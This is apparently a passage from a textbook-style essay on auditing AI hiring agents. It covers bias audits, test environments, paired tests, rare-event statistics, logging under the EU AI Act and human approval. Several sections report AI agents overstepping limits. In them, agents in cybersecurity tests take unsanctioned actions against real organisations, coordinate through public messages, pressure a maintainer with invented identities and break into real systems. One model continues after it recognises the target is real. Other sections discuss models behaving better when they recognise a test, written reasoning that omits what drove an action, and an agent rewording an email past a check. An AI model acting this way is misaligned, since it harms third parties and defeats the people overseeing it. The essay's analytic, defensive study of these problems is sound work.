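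A correct result can also mislead. Raji and colleagues describe how Clearview AI advertised its face recognition as 100% accurate for all demographic groups, citing a civil liberties organisation's test method, while it faced legal action over how it collected people's photographs. An employer could similarly publish an impact ratio of 0.95 for a model that can't distinguish good supervisors from bad ones.

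Defenders of auditing mostly accept these examples but argue that better rules could prevent them. Raji and colleagues compared audit systems in fields such as finance, health care and environmental protection, and found that nearly all had specific standards. A common standard lets readers compare audits and notice omissions. But New York has a formula and still got poor audits, and a narrow formula can make it easier to pass an audit that examines nothing else.

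Experimental evidence indicates that the auditor's independence matters. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the firms that audited their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to assign auditors at random to some factories, pay them a fixed fee from a central fund and recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. Nobody has run a comparable trial with AI audits, and measurements of bias are harder to recheck than pollution readings. Still, a city could assign auditors to employers in much the same way.

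An independent auditor can do little without access to the system. New York's law puts its duties on the employer, but the software company usually holds the model and the training data. Employers can demand access for their auditors in contract negotiations, but small employers have little bargaining power, so lawmakers would probably have to put a duty on the software company too. Outside researchers need legal protection as well as access.

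An audit does not by itself make anyone fix what the auditor finds. Facebook (now Meta) commissioned a civil rights audit in 2018, and the German Marshall Fund describes the auditors as independent and their 89-page final report as highly critical. The company said it would adopt more of their proposals but not all, and nobody could compel it to do more. Employers in New York also have no duty to act on their bias audits.

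Banning every tool with a ratio below 0.8 would often punish employers for bad luck. If an employer has 40 applicants of each sex and everyone has a 35% chance of advancing, one sex will have a ratio below 0.8 about 45% of the time. It would be more sensible to require employers to investigate a low ratio, publish an explanation, and either correct the model or justify keeping it by a set date.

Connecticut's new law gives employers a different incentive to audit. Sheppard's *The Machine Learning Curve* (2026) reports that an employer can't defend itself against a discrimination complaint by pointing out that it used an automated tool, but courts may consider evidence that it tested for bias. This may tempt some employers to buy a flattering audit, though a court can at least question them about who chose the auditor, what the auditor could see and how they responded to the result.

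## Auditing an agent

To audit the CV-scoring model, an auditor mainly needs to know who advanced. The recruiting agent can do harm while reaching an ordinary decision, so she has to examine whole runs. She has to choose the test environment as well as the inputs, because search results and applicants' replies affect what the agent does. The events she most needs to know about, such as the agent writing to an applicant's current employer, may be too rare to appear in a test of normal size.

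Auditing only the language model inside the agent wouldn't show which candidates reach the recruiter, though it would be easier. In *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated*, Gao and Jiang (2026) had the same models screen 600 invented pairs of CV and job advert in two ways. In one, the model read both documents and scored the match in a single call. In the other, one agent saw only the advert and represented the employer, while another saw only the CV and represented the candidate. The two agents exchanged questions and answers until fixed rules decided the outcome.

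With GPT-5.5, the single call advanced 200 applications and the two agents advanced 236. The researchers then adjusted the single call's cut-off so that both procedures passed about the same number of borderline applications, and ran each procedure three times. The single call passed 43 applications in all three runs and the two agents passed 36, but only 24 applications were in both groups. An employer could therefore switch procedures, keep the same language model and pass rate, and still send the recruiter different applicants. The experiment doesn't show which procedure chooses better, or whether the conversation between the agents caused the difference, because the decision rules also differed.

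### Setting up the test

The auditor starts by fixing the agent's configuration, which means its model version, standing instructions, tools, permissions and stored notes. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) shows why the version matters. In its experiment, shopping agents chose among eight products displayed in shuffled positions in a mock online shop. The preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the bottom row, but the official release favoured the top row. After a routine update from one to the other, an audit of the preview would have been wrong about the direction of the bias.

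She also resets the agent's memory before each run, because otherwise the five-hundredth result could depend on the 499 before it. If the provider won't let her hold the model version constant, she can repeat some early tests at the end to see whether the results have changed.

Next she builds a test environment where the agent can act without contacting real people. For the recruiting agent, this could include a mailbox that accepts messages but delivers none, a copy of the job board, and invented applicants. Some applicants should reply late, misunderstand the question or get annoyed, since the test would be easy if they all cooperated. She should also plant traps, such as a court report about a different woman who shares an applicant's name. For the coding agent, she could leave a configuration file containing an access key to a dummy database.

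Then she writes down what the agent must not do. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) argue in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* that an organisation can't measure compliance unless it has set explicit limits on the agent's actions. The paper reports the views of 30 experts at a workshop, but this point hardly needs experimental evidence. If the agent is judged only on whether it fills the posts, a run in which it also writes to ten current employers counts as a success.

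A program can check whether an agent follows a rule such as "write only to addresses that applicants have given", but people have to judge whether its questions are intrusive. At least two people should judge the same sample of messages so that the auditor can measure how often they disagree.

The results of 1,000 runs might look like this (the figures are invented):

| | No forbidden action | At least one forbidden action |
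|---|---|---|
| Agent filled the posts | 880 | 15 |
| Agent did not fill the posts | 103 | 2 |

Reporting only the success rate would give 89.5%, a figure that includes 15 runs in which the agent broke a rule. Reporting only violations would be no better, because an agent could comply with every rule about sending by never sending anything.

### Repeating the runs and reading the records

One run per test case isn't enough, because an agent can reach different results on the same application. In Gao and Jiang's two-agent procedure with GPT-5.5, 28 of 191 borderline applications passed in only one or two of three identical runs. A single run would have hidden this inconsistency. Human recruiters are inconsistent too, so this alone doesn't discredit the procedure, but an employer ought to know how often it happens.

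Auditing an agent requires reviewing records of what it did. At ten minutes per run, reading 1,000 runs would take about 167 hours, so in practice a program searches the records and people check the runs it flags. They should also read a random sample of the runs it didn't flag to find out what it misses.

It also helps to examine each stage separately. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI recruitment, recommends asking where a disparity enters. For instance, comparable candidates may see different jobs, or software may lose more information from CVs in some languages or layouts than in others. The review also describes an audit of a public employment system in which overall parity between men and women could hide disparities by age and salary level.

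Finally, the auditor reports each rate with its uncertainty and the conditions of the test. In the invented documentation for the recruiting agent, the agent wrote to someone other than the applicant in 10 of 500 runs, a rate of 2% with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.1% to 3.6%. The interval covers only chance variation between similar runs. If all 500 runs were for supervisor posts, an employer can't infer from it what the agent would do when hiring nurses.

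### Changing one thing at a time

Paired tests, such as sending in the same CV under two names, also work on agents, provided the auditor can control what they see.

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that shopped in a browser. Each agent had two similar products open in separate tabs and could click, scroll and go back until it put one of them in the cart. The researchers' software intercepted the pages and added a phrase such as "This product is a best seller!" to one product, the other, or neither. They used ten phrases and 50 pairs of products, and ran more than 80,000 trials with 17 language models. They also gave 30 people the same choices.

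A phrase raised the probability of choosing a product by about 10 percentage points for people and 37 points for an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4. The agent's increase was 56 points when the two products also had the same price and rating. The phrases had little effect on GPT-4.1 Nano, which mostly bought the product shown first. Being shown first raised a product's chances by 89 points.

The paper concludes that agents are more susceptible than people on every dimension it measured. That conclusion is too strong, because in the trials that allow a direct comparison, nine of the 17 models responded less to the added phrases than people did. The models are also more than a year old, and the experiment covers only choices between two products. But the method would suit an audit of the recruiting agent. The auditor could intercept the agent's search results and add the misleading court report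 in half the runs. Any difference in what the agent did next would be due to the report or to chance.

*AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models on profiles for hiring, lending and medical triage. Each profile was given six names, each suggesting a white, black or Hispanic man or woman. The models made 7,909 decisions, each in a separate call, so they had no record of the same profile under another name.

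The paper's most useful result for auditors concerns a mistake in an earlier draft. That draft measured noise as the difference between two scores for the same profile, and compared this with the gap between the highest and lowest scores across the six names. But the highest and lowest of six random scores are usually further apart than two random scores. Suppose a model's score for one CV varies from call to call with a standard deviation of 4 points. Two scores will differ by 4.5 points on average, while the highest and lowest of six will differ by 10.1. The ratio is 2.25 even if the names make no difference. The draft reported a ratio of about 2.4 as substantial bias.

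With the error corrected, they found only a small effect in hiring, between 0.16 and 0.31 standard deviations, or about one point out of 100 in the example above. Names suggesting white men got the lowest scores, which is the opposite of what such audits usually find. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026; different researchers from Gao and Jiang above) tested 14 models with 24,024 pairs of applications each, and also report that the direction of hiring bias reversed across model generations. An employer therefore can't assume that a new model is biased in the same direction as the one it replaces.

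Neither study of names tested an agent that takes actions. Morla and colleagues asked for a decision in a single call, and although the model could request more information in some tests, it never received any. A name test of the recruiting agent would have to cover whole runs. Unlike the CV-scoring model, the agent also looks applicants up online, so changing a name changes the search results too, and the two runs differ in more than the name. The auditor could supply identical search results for both names to isolate the effect of the name, then repeat the test with realistic results, since the agent will see whatever a search for a real applicant's name brings up.

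### Rare events and long runs

Paired tests are good at finding tendencies but poor at finding rare disasters. Suppose the recruiting agent completes 1,000 independent runs without breaking a rule. As with the 500 test deletions in the impact assessment, the true violation rate may still be above zero. The 95% upper limit on that rate is about 0.3%, because 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 5%. (Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives roughly the same limit.) A provider whose customers start 10,000 runs a day could therefore still see up to 30 violations a day.

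To lower the limit to one violation a day, the auditor would need about 30,000 clean runs. If the program that searches the records finds only 80% of violations, the limit for her original 1,000 runs rises from 30 a day to about 37.

She can learn more by staging the dangerous situation. Suppose the agent finds a report about the wrong person in one of every 200 ordinary runs, and in 10% of those runs it then writes to the applicant's current employer. That is 0.05% of all runs, or five letters a day. She would need about 60,000 ordinary runs to see 300 such situations, but she can stage 300 directly. However, she can only stage situations she has thought of.

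The longer an agent runs, the more likely it is to make a mistake. If it has an independent 1% chance of making a mistake at each step, it has about a 39% chance of making at least one in 50 steps (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). An error rate that is acceptable for a single score from a predictive model can therefore be too high for an agent's run.

The 39% figure is based on the assumption that a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at the next, but in real runs it often does. If the agent confuses two women at step 5, it may get everything after that wrong too, so the mistakes are concentrated in fewer runs. With the same average error rate of 1% per step, the share of runs with at least one mistake could be anywhere from 1% to 50%, depending on how the mistakes cluster. An agent may also correct itself. If it catches nine out of ten mistakes before they have any effect, the 39% falls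 to about 5%. It is better to measure the error rate over whole runs than to calculate it from single steps.

### When agents influence one another

The limit of 0.3% assumes that the runs are independent, but agents that communicate can break this assumption. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests the capabilities of advanced models. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test from July in which agents had access to the open internet. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned actions online that targeted real people or organisations, 19 in total. One agent also left public messages for others working on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing accounts and files it had set up, and later agents found and used them.

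The 19 actions occurred in ten of the 122 runs, or 8%, and the usual formula gives a confidence interval of about 4% to 14%. The runs weren't independent, as the formula requires, because the actions came mainly from a single sustained line of activity, according to AISI. The rate also varied widely between models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

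The effect on a clean result can be just as large. Suppose the 1,000 runs came from 50 groups of 20 agents that could read one another's messages, and that whenever one agent broke a rule, the rest of its group copied it. The auditor would then have only 50 independent observations, and the upper limit would be 5.8% of groups. At 10,000 runs a day, that is up to 29 groups, or 580 runs. Agents can also improve one another's behavior, for instance by catching mistakes, but an auditor who tests each agent alone can't tell which effect is stronger. Morla and colleagues cite a credit-scoring simulation in which several agents together produced a bias that didn't come from any single agent.

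One run of the recruiting agent may leave notes in the applicant database that another run reads. Applicants may also adapt to the agent. Allouah and colleagues had an AI system rewrite product descriptions for sellers, and in a quarter of the experiments a single rewrite significantly increased the product's share of shopping agents' choices. Applicants could have their CVs rewritten in the same way, and the employer's applicants would then differ from those in the test.

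Agents that never communicate can still fail together if they rely on the same model. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 agents in their index rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini, so one faulty update could affect many employers on the same day.

When agents share an environment, the auditor should give each group of agents a fresh copy of it and treat each group, not each run, as one observation. This leaves far fewer observations, but it keeps the auditor from understating the uncertainty in the results.

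### Audits that cause harm

In the most serious case in AISI's test, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the models' full capabilities. It had no monitoring designed to watch the test in real time. Some tasks were also misconfigured, so the agent wrongly concluded that it couldn't succeed within the rules. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards breaking the rules, although the same behaviour occurred in runs where the agent had what it needed. An auditor should check that her tasks are possible. She might still include a few impossible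 ones and report them separately, since managers sometimes assign impossible tasks, such as finding four supervisors when only three people have applied.

The other case came to light after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 of the company's own test runs. In six of them, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the internet was available because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that ran the test environment. Anthropic managed to contact two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the access.

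Six in 141,006 is about one run in 23,500. An auditor who read 1,000 of those runs at random would have a 96% chance of missing all six. Four of the six came from the same test, in which an invented company happened to share its name with a real website.

Both organisations were testing whether models could break into computers, so their figures don't measure how often a recruiting agent would do harm. But an audit of the recruiting agent could go wrong in much the same way. If the mailbox can send real messages, one meant for an invented applicant's invented employer could reach a real company. The auditor should therefore use technical controls to block delivery. She also needs someone watching who can stop the test, and a plan for telling anyone it affects. If the test harms a stranger, she is responsible, just as the employer would be if the agent did harm in normal use.

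AISI is adding finer network controls and live monitoring. AISI and Anthropic both plan to have METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, review what happened.

### When a model recognises a test

A sealed environment is safer, but the agent may find it easier to recognise as a test. If an agent behaves better when it recognises a test, the audit will overstate how well it behaves in use. Suppose the recruiting agent breaks a rule in 1% of the runs it treats as real and in none that it recognises as tests, and it recognises 80% of the auditor's runs. The auditor will measure a rate of 0.2%, although the rate in use is 1%. More runs would narrow the confidence interval around 0.2% but wouldn't correct the error.

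The incidents at Anthropic show the opposite error, in which a model mistakes real systems for part of a test. Mythos 5 correctly wrote in its reasoning that its next step would be an attack if the internet were real, but then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real, but continued. An internal research model stopped once it recognised that its target was real. Anthropic sees this as consistent with newer models responding better, but warns that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

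AISI can't yet tell when its agents were treating the situation as real, and describes the evidence so far as mixed. Neither report measures how much better a model behaves when it correctly recognises a test, so an auditor can't adjust her results by a known amount.

An auditor could use a paired test to check whether an agent behaves differently when it believes its situation isn't real. The auditor would run the agent in a sealed environment and tell it in only half the runs that everything was simulated. If it broke more rules in one half, the auditor would know that its view of the situation mattered. The test wouldn't reveal whether the agent had worked out for itself that it was in a simulation, and its written reasoning may not mention this either. A comparison with records from ordinary use would be more convincing, if the organization using the agent keeps them.

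### Who may examine the developers

The employer's auditor can test the recruiting agent but can't see how the developer of its language model trained and tested that model. Several American measures from 2026 address who can see this information.

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed in July, requires large AI developers to have an independent third party audit their compliance every year, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). California and New York already had similar laws on transparency and safety, but without this requirement. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the requirement as a move away from relying on developers' own reports. The audits become compulsory on 1 January 2028, a year after the rest of the law starts to take effect, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois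 Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

California is organising the supply of auditors. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) records that the governor approved Senate Bill 813 on 9 September. According to a press release from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, it sets up independent verification organisations to assess AI systems and models under a voluntary framework that starts on 1 January 2027. CIO Dive reports that the governor signed Assembly Bill 1405 at the same time, which creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity. Illinois has made yearly audits mandatory for developers, but neither California measure does so.

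Developers have also made voluntary commitments, such as the White House accord with AI companies. In September 2026, some also pledged to accept embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. An embedded evaluator could learn things that a yearly auditor would miss, such as which tests the company ran and then abandoned. But if the company can end the arrangement at any time, it could do so after an unwelcome finding.

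The Illinois audit is harder to avoid, but the developer still hires the auditor, just as factories in Gujarat hired theirs before the regulator's trial. California's registry could help by excluding auditors who aren't independent, though a developer could still pick the most lenient registered auditor.

None of these measures would show the employer how its recruiting agent behaves. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) summarises the Illinois law as covering matters such as catastrophic risk, cybersecurity and the developer's internal governance, none of which covers an agent's letter to an applicant's current employer. The law also sets rules for publishing audit results, so from 2028 the employer may be able to read some findings about the model's developer. The employer and the agent's provider will have to test for themselves whether the agent, with this employer's instructions and mailbox,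 writes to people it shouldn't.

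## Keeping records of what an agent did

An audit shows how a system tends to behave, but finding out what it did to one applicant requires a record made at the time. For the CV-scoring model, each applicant's record needs only the CV as the model received it, the model version, the score, and the recruiter's decision. If an applicant disputes her score of 58, the employer can run the same CV through the same version and should get 58 again.

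The employer can't check the recruiting agent this way, because a second run may go differently and anything nobody recorded the first time may be gone. The agent therefore needs a log, a record of events that a system writes as it operates. The log has to include the agent's searches and messages as well as its final decision.

### What the AI Act requires

From December 2027, high-risk hiring systems must be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to the law's text, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* page, the log must cover events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, and events that the provider and deployer need for their monitoring.

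The Act lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Those logs must include when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, what input led to a match, and who verified the result. It has no such list for hiring systems. The recruiting agent's provider could log only the start and end of each run and the final decisions, and claim that these were the relevant events. The claim would be weak, since a letter to an applicant's current employer is clearly relevant to identifying risks. But the provider has to think of such letters when it designs the log, with no list in the Act to prompt it.

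Deployers must keep the logs for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose requires it, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change this period. Flux Point Studios, a software vendor, reports that Article 19 sets the same minimum for providers, while Article 18 requires them to keep the technical documentation for ten years. Two years after a run, an authority might therefore be able to read the documentation of the agent's design but not the logs of what it did.

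Six months could easily be too short a time to keep logs. An applicant who loses her job may not learn for a year that a letter caused it. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) give the example of an agent that continually hires people and evaluates their performance, where a bias might become visible only after years. They suggest that some logs may have to outlast the agent.

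The duties also cover only logs that a company controls. If the recruiting agent runs on its provider's servers, the employer may control very few of the agent's logs. The company behind the language model may keep almost no logs. When Chan and colleagues wrote, some cloud companies offered business customers language models without logging, though Google's version still kept logs for 72 hours.

### Five conditions for a usable log

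Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, work out what a log needs by starting from the finding an auditor has to reach. A complete finding names an action, the context in which it happened, whether it broke a rule, who was responsible, and what protects the evidence from tampering. Each part depends on a condition, and each condition has two measures:

| Condition | Question it answers | First measure | Second measure |
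|---|---|---|---|
| Recoverable actions | What did the agent do? | Share of relevant actions in the log | Average share of the necessary fields per logged action |
| Coverage of the whole run | What led up to it? | Share of the run's phases in the log | Steps or time missing |
| Checkable rules | Did it break a rule? | Share of rules that the log can settle | Delay until the log shows a violation |
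| Attribution | Who was responsible? | Share of actions traceable all the way back | Average number of links recovered |
| Integrity | Can anyone trust the log? | Level of protection, 0 to 3 | Time needed to verify the log |

The first condition needs two measures because a log can include every action and still have too little detail to be useful. An auditor who reads "Sent email, 10:42" learns that the recruiting agent sent an email, but she also needs the address and the text.

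For the second condition, Nian and colleagues describe an agent that reads customer records and drafts an email. An automatic check blocks the first version, the agent rewords it, and a person approves the second version. The log shows only that the agent read the records and sent an email, so an auditor can't distinguish an ordinary email from an attempt to get around the check. Today's tools rarely record retries, approvals and handovers as separate phases. Counting the missing phases doesn't show how much of the record is missing either, because a log that lacks one phase in ten could be missing a single step or a thousand.

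The third condition covers only rules that a program can check. The rule about writing only to applicants' own addresses qualifies if the log includes the addresses.

Attribution means tracing an action back to whoever started it. A manager gives the recruiting agent a task, the agent may pass part of it to a second agent, and the second agent may use another company's add-on to send the message. If the log records only the second agent, the auditor knows what sent the message but not who asked for it or who chose the add-on.

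Log integrity has four levels. At level 0, anyone with access can change the log unnoticed, as in an ordinary database table. At level 1, the log accepts new entries, but nobody can delete or reorder old ones. At level 2, each entry contains a hash of the previous entry, a short string of characters calculated from that entry's contents. If somebody edits an entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. At level 3, the system also signs the entries digitally, so outsiders can verify them without trusting the system that wrote them.

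Even a level 3 log can be misleading. A company that holds the signing key could rewrite the whole log and sign it again, unless it has regularly sent the latest hash to an outsider such as its auditor. Signing an old log proves only that nobody has changed it since. Signatures also can't fill in events that nobody logged.

### One missing field

Suppose an auditor examines a run in which the recruiting agent took 40 relevant actions (all figures are illustrative). The log contains 36 of them, so its coverage is 36 / 40 = 0.9. Each entry should have five fields: the time, the type of action, the person or system it affected, its content, and any approval. Every entry has only the first four, so the second measure is 4 / 5 = 0.8. The employer has ten rules for the agent, and the auditor can check compliance with six of them from the log, a share of 6 / 10 = 0.6.

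The log contains 36 × 4 = 144 of the 200 fields it should contain, or 72%, and the missing field is always the approval. Suppose the employer now requires a recruiter to approve every rejection. The auditor can see whom the agent rejected, when, and in what words, but not whether anyone approved. She can't call this a violation, because the recruiter may have approved every rejection in a system that didn't record it. The log is therefore not enough to check compliance with this rule or with three others that involve approvals.

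Nian and colleagues prove a general result: a log can't show whether a rule was followed if checking the rule requires a field that is missing from every entry that could supply it. The check needs all the required fields, and the entries combined still lack one. Adding more entries without that field doesn't help, however detailed they are.

The result holds only for fields that a rule needs in every case. If the rule were "no rejection without approval, and none after 31 March", a rejection on 2 April would break the rule whether or not anyone had approved it.

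The average of 0.8 doesn't show how bad the problem is. It would be the same if each entry lacked a different field, but the auditor would then have the approvals for most rejections and could probably find some violations. An employer would do better to write its rules first, list the fields each rule needs, and check that the log has them all before the agent starts work.

The log also can't prove that the agent followed the rule against writing to an applicant's current employer, because four actions are missing from it. Even if none of the 36 logged actions is such a letter, one of the missing four could be. A letter of this kind among the 36 would still prove that the agent broke the rule.

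An auditor can't tell from the log alone how many actions an agent took. She needs a second source, such as the mail server's own list of sent messages. An employer could compare the two every month at little cost. If the mail server sent 500 messages from the agent's account and the log has 480, somebody should look for the other 20. Nian and colleagues leave open the related problem of how to tell a phase that never happened from one that nobody recorded, but they suggest explicitly marking when each phase begins and ends.

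### Whether such logs are practical

Nian and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence for their argument. One is a program's scan of the code of six well-known open-source agent projects, which produced 617 security findings, 44% of them rated critical by the program. Most concerned tools that accept the language model's output without checking it. This is only indirect evidence about logs, because insecure tools make a log less trustworthy, but a project could have many such flaws and still record every action. The count may also include many false alarms. When a later version of the same program scanned OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, automatic sorting classed 615 of 680 findings as likely false alarms.

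The second kind of evidence is about speed. A tool called Aegis intercepts each action before it happens, checks it against the rules, and writes a signed, hash-chained entry. In a test of 1,000 actions, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of actions were delayed by no more than about 23 milliseconds. The paper's abstract presents this figure as the delay from checking with tamper-evident records, but the listed components of the delay don't include signing. A language model typically takes far longer to respond, between 1 and 30 seconds. At 12,000 actions a year, the recruiting agent would lose less than two minutes in total, not counting time spent waiting for a person's approval, so delay isn't a good reason to do without a log.

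Aegis does less well on attribution. It records which component took an action and in which session, but not the whole chain of requests that led to it.

The third experiment tested what an auditor can recover without a log. Groups of four to six agents wrote text together, with a hidden statistical pattern in each agent's choice of words. Someone who knew the patterns could attribute 82% to 87% of the text to the right agent. In a harder test without agent names, the figure fell to between 21% and 24%. The alternatives attributed at most 4% correctly, but even 24% is far too low to hold anyone responsible. The method also requires someone to build in the patterns beforehand, and it can't recover an approval that nobody wrote down.

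All three tools come from Nian and colleagues' own group, and the researchers say that independent replication would strengthen their case. They haven't fully audited a system in real use, and they don't say which scores are good enough. The evidence therefore shows that a good log is technically feasible, but not yet that it helps auditors reach better findings.

### Identifying the agent to others

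The employer's log doesn't help a stranger who doesn't know whose agent contacted her. When the coding agent opens the logistics company's database with a forgotten but valid key, the company may see only an ordinary login. Chan and colleagues propose adding agent identifiers to an agent's messages or requests so that other parties can tell that an agent is involved, or which one. In a request to a database or website, the identifier could be an extra line of text that the receiving system reads automatically.

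An identifier can come with information about the agent, such as its permissions, tools, and the companies behind it. If the applicant's current employer reported the letter, a regulator could use the identifier to find the company that runs the agent and tell it to investigate or stop.

Someone has to decide who may see this information. If it included the agent's goal, a search engine's operator could work out that a named person was applying for a supervisor's job. It would be safer to give other parties only a reference number and let a regulator look up the rest.

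Identifiers work best with companies that want their agents to be identifiable, since a fraudster would remove them. Services can refuse requests without an identifier, but they may not recognise an agent that looks like an ordinary user. An identifier also helps only if the recipient records it. The organisations that Anthropic contacted about its models' break-ins hadn't noticed the break-ins.

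### Handovers between firms

Chan and colleagues want both the company that runs an agent and the operators of its tools to keep activity logs, which are records of the agent's inputs and outputs. Even if each log is accurate, the logs together may not show what went wrong between the companies.

Suppose the recruiting agent offers an applicant an interview on "03/02", meaning 3 February, and the applicant's scheduling agent reads this as 2 March. The employer's log shows that she accepted the interview and didn't turn up. Her log shows an interview in March, so she can't make sense of being rejected in February. Neither log records the misreading unless both sides kept the exact text and how they interpreted it.

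An August 2026 opinion piece in Observer describes the same problem in a hypothetical chain of medical agents, where one helps with a diagnosis, another writes the prescription, and a third dispenses the wrong drug. It argues that companies have little reason to fix this, because a record of the handover would also show who is to blame. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) add in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* that components can each pass their own safety review and still break a rule when combined. Records about each component are then too coarse to show how the harm happened.

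The technical repair is fairly simple. Both sides could give each handover a shared reference number and store the message as sent and as received. Getting companies to do this is harder. According to the piece in Observer, large buyers will demand it in their contracts before regulators do, much as insurers and buyers did with maintenance records in aviation. That could work for the employer and its provider, but an applicant can't negotiate a contract with either. Nian and colleagues also list as an unsolved problem how several companies could reach a joint finding when none is willing or able to show the others its full log.

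### What recording costs

The recruiting agent's records need little storage, which is probably what people worry about first. At 50 kilobytes per action, 12,000 actions a year take up 600 megabytes. But if an agent that works by looking at a screen saved one half-megabyte image per second, it would produce about 14 gigabytes in an eight-hour day, and someone would have to decide what to delete.

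Privacy is a bigger problem. A full log of the recruiting agent's work contains the messages it read in the mailbox and whatever it found about applicants online. That includes the court report about the wrong woman, who has never dealt with the employer. The coding agent's log might contain the access key the agent found, which would give attackers a reason to steal the log.

Chan and colleagues suggest varying how much detail the log has and who can see it. A researcher might get only summary statistics, while an investigator with a good reason could see named records. An employer could also keep addresses, times and approvals for years but delete the full text of harmless messages after six months. It could delete an applicant's details without breaking the chain of hashes if it stored them separately and kept only a hash of them in the log. Nian and colleagues consider techniques like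 this plausible, but haven't shown that the remaining log would be good enough for an audit.

Deleting data can also protect the company that holds it more than the people it describes. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) cites a British court case about police face recognition. To protect privacy, the police had deleted the images of people the system didn't match, which made it harder to assess whether the system was fair.

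The same paper reports a survey of 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems, though not specifically agents. Most of their organisations already kept records, and 87% did so automatically. But 47% said their organisation used records to monitor or improve staff performance. The recruiting agent's log would make this easy, because once it includes approvals, the employer can see how many rejections the recruiter approves per hour and how long she spends on each. The AI Act requires employers to inform workers before using a high-risk system on them, but informing the recruiter doesn't limit how her manager uses the log.

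In the survey, 23 respondents said that employees had resisted or avoided record-keeping, and one described staff who changed data in bulk to meet their targets and changed it back after the audit. A recruiter who knows that her manager times her approvals might leave each CV open for a minute without reading it, which would look like careful review in the log. Employers could reduce the temptation by barring managers from using the log to rate staff.

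Most of Chappidi and colleagues' respondents who noticed changes in their organisation thought the changes were good, such as better compliance. Only 9% of respondents said their organisation recorded information about other people affected by the system's outcomes, compared with 41% for users. That is good for those people's privacy, but it may leave little evidence when one of them complains. The researchers recruited respondents online, and most had five years' experience or less, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere.

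### The agent's own account of its reasons

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, but this text can leave out things that influenced the action. Researchers test for this by asking a model a question, then adding a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model changes its answer to match, the hint influenced it, and the written reasoning should mention the hint. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) reports that in a study by Chen and colleagues, models mentioned the hint in well under 20% of cases.

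That study dates from 2025, and newer models may do better. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reviews evidence that models trained to reason are more faithful than others, though far from perfect. It also tests models by inserting mistakes into their reasoning and checking whether they affect what follows, since a model that ignores a mistake wasn't relying on that part. It concludes that the role of the reasoning depends on how difficult the task is. Rejecting an applicant may be an easy task for the recruiting agent, in which case its reasoning may not show why it did so.

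*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) finds that agents carry out the decisions they state but often fail to draw the right conclusions from their own reasoning. The reasoning may then correctly predict the action without justifying it. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes research in which models seemed faithful but left out important factors, with large differences between model families.

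Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that the court report influenced a rejection, but the agent's reasoning includes only a missing qualification. If such influences appear in the reasoning 20% of the time when they are real, and never when they aren't, the probability falls only to 0.4 / 0.9, or about 44%. A factor's absence from the reasoning is therefore poor evidence that it did not matter.

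An agent's written reasoning is better evidence of why it acted when it mentions something damaging. If the agent writes that it will ask an applicant's current employer about a court report, and then does, there is little reason to doubt that the reasoning led to the action. Anthropic also used such text to review incidents in its tests. The reasoning is therefore worth logging, although the model's provider may supply only a summary. Asking the agent afterwards is less useful, because it may simply make up a plausible explanation.

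If the employer has saved everything the agent saw, it can check the explanation by running the agent in pairs, once with the court report and once without it. The results would be better evidence than anything the agent wrote, so an employer that can't keep everything should discard the agent's reasoning before the search results and messages the agent received.

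## Limiting an agent's authority and placing human approval

A log can show that the recruiting agent wrote to an applicant's current employer, but only after the letter has been sent. To prevent this, the hiring employer has to block the agent from sending such letters or have someone check them first. Laws on automated decisions rely heavily on human checks, which legislators designed for reviewing predictions.

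### What reviewers were meant to do

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and affect them legally or in a similarly significant way. It allows exceptions, for example if the person explicitly consents, but she can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision. The article doesn't apply if a recruiter really makes the decision herself. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. By the same reasoning, the scores from the employer's CV-scoring model may count as automated decisions on the 1,600 applications that the recruiter never opens.

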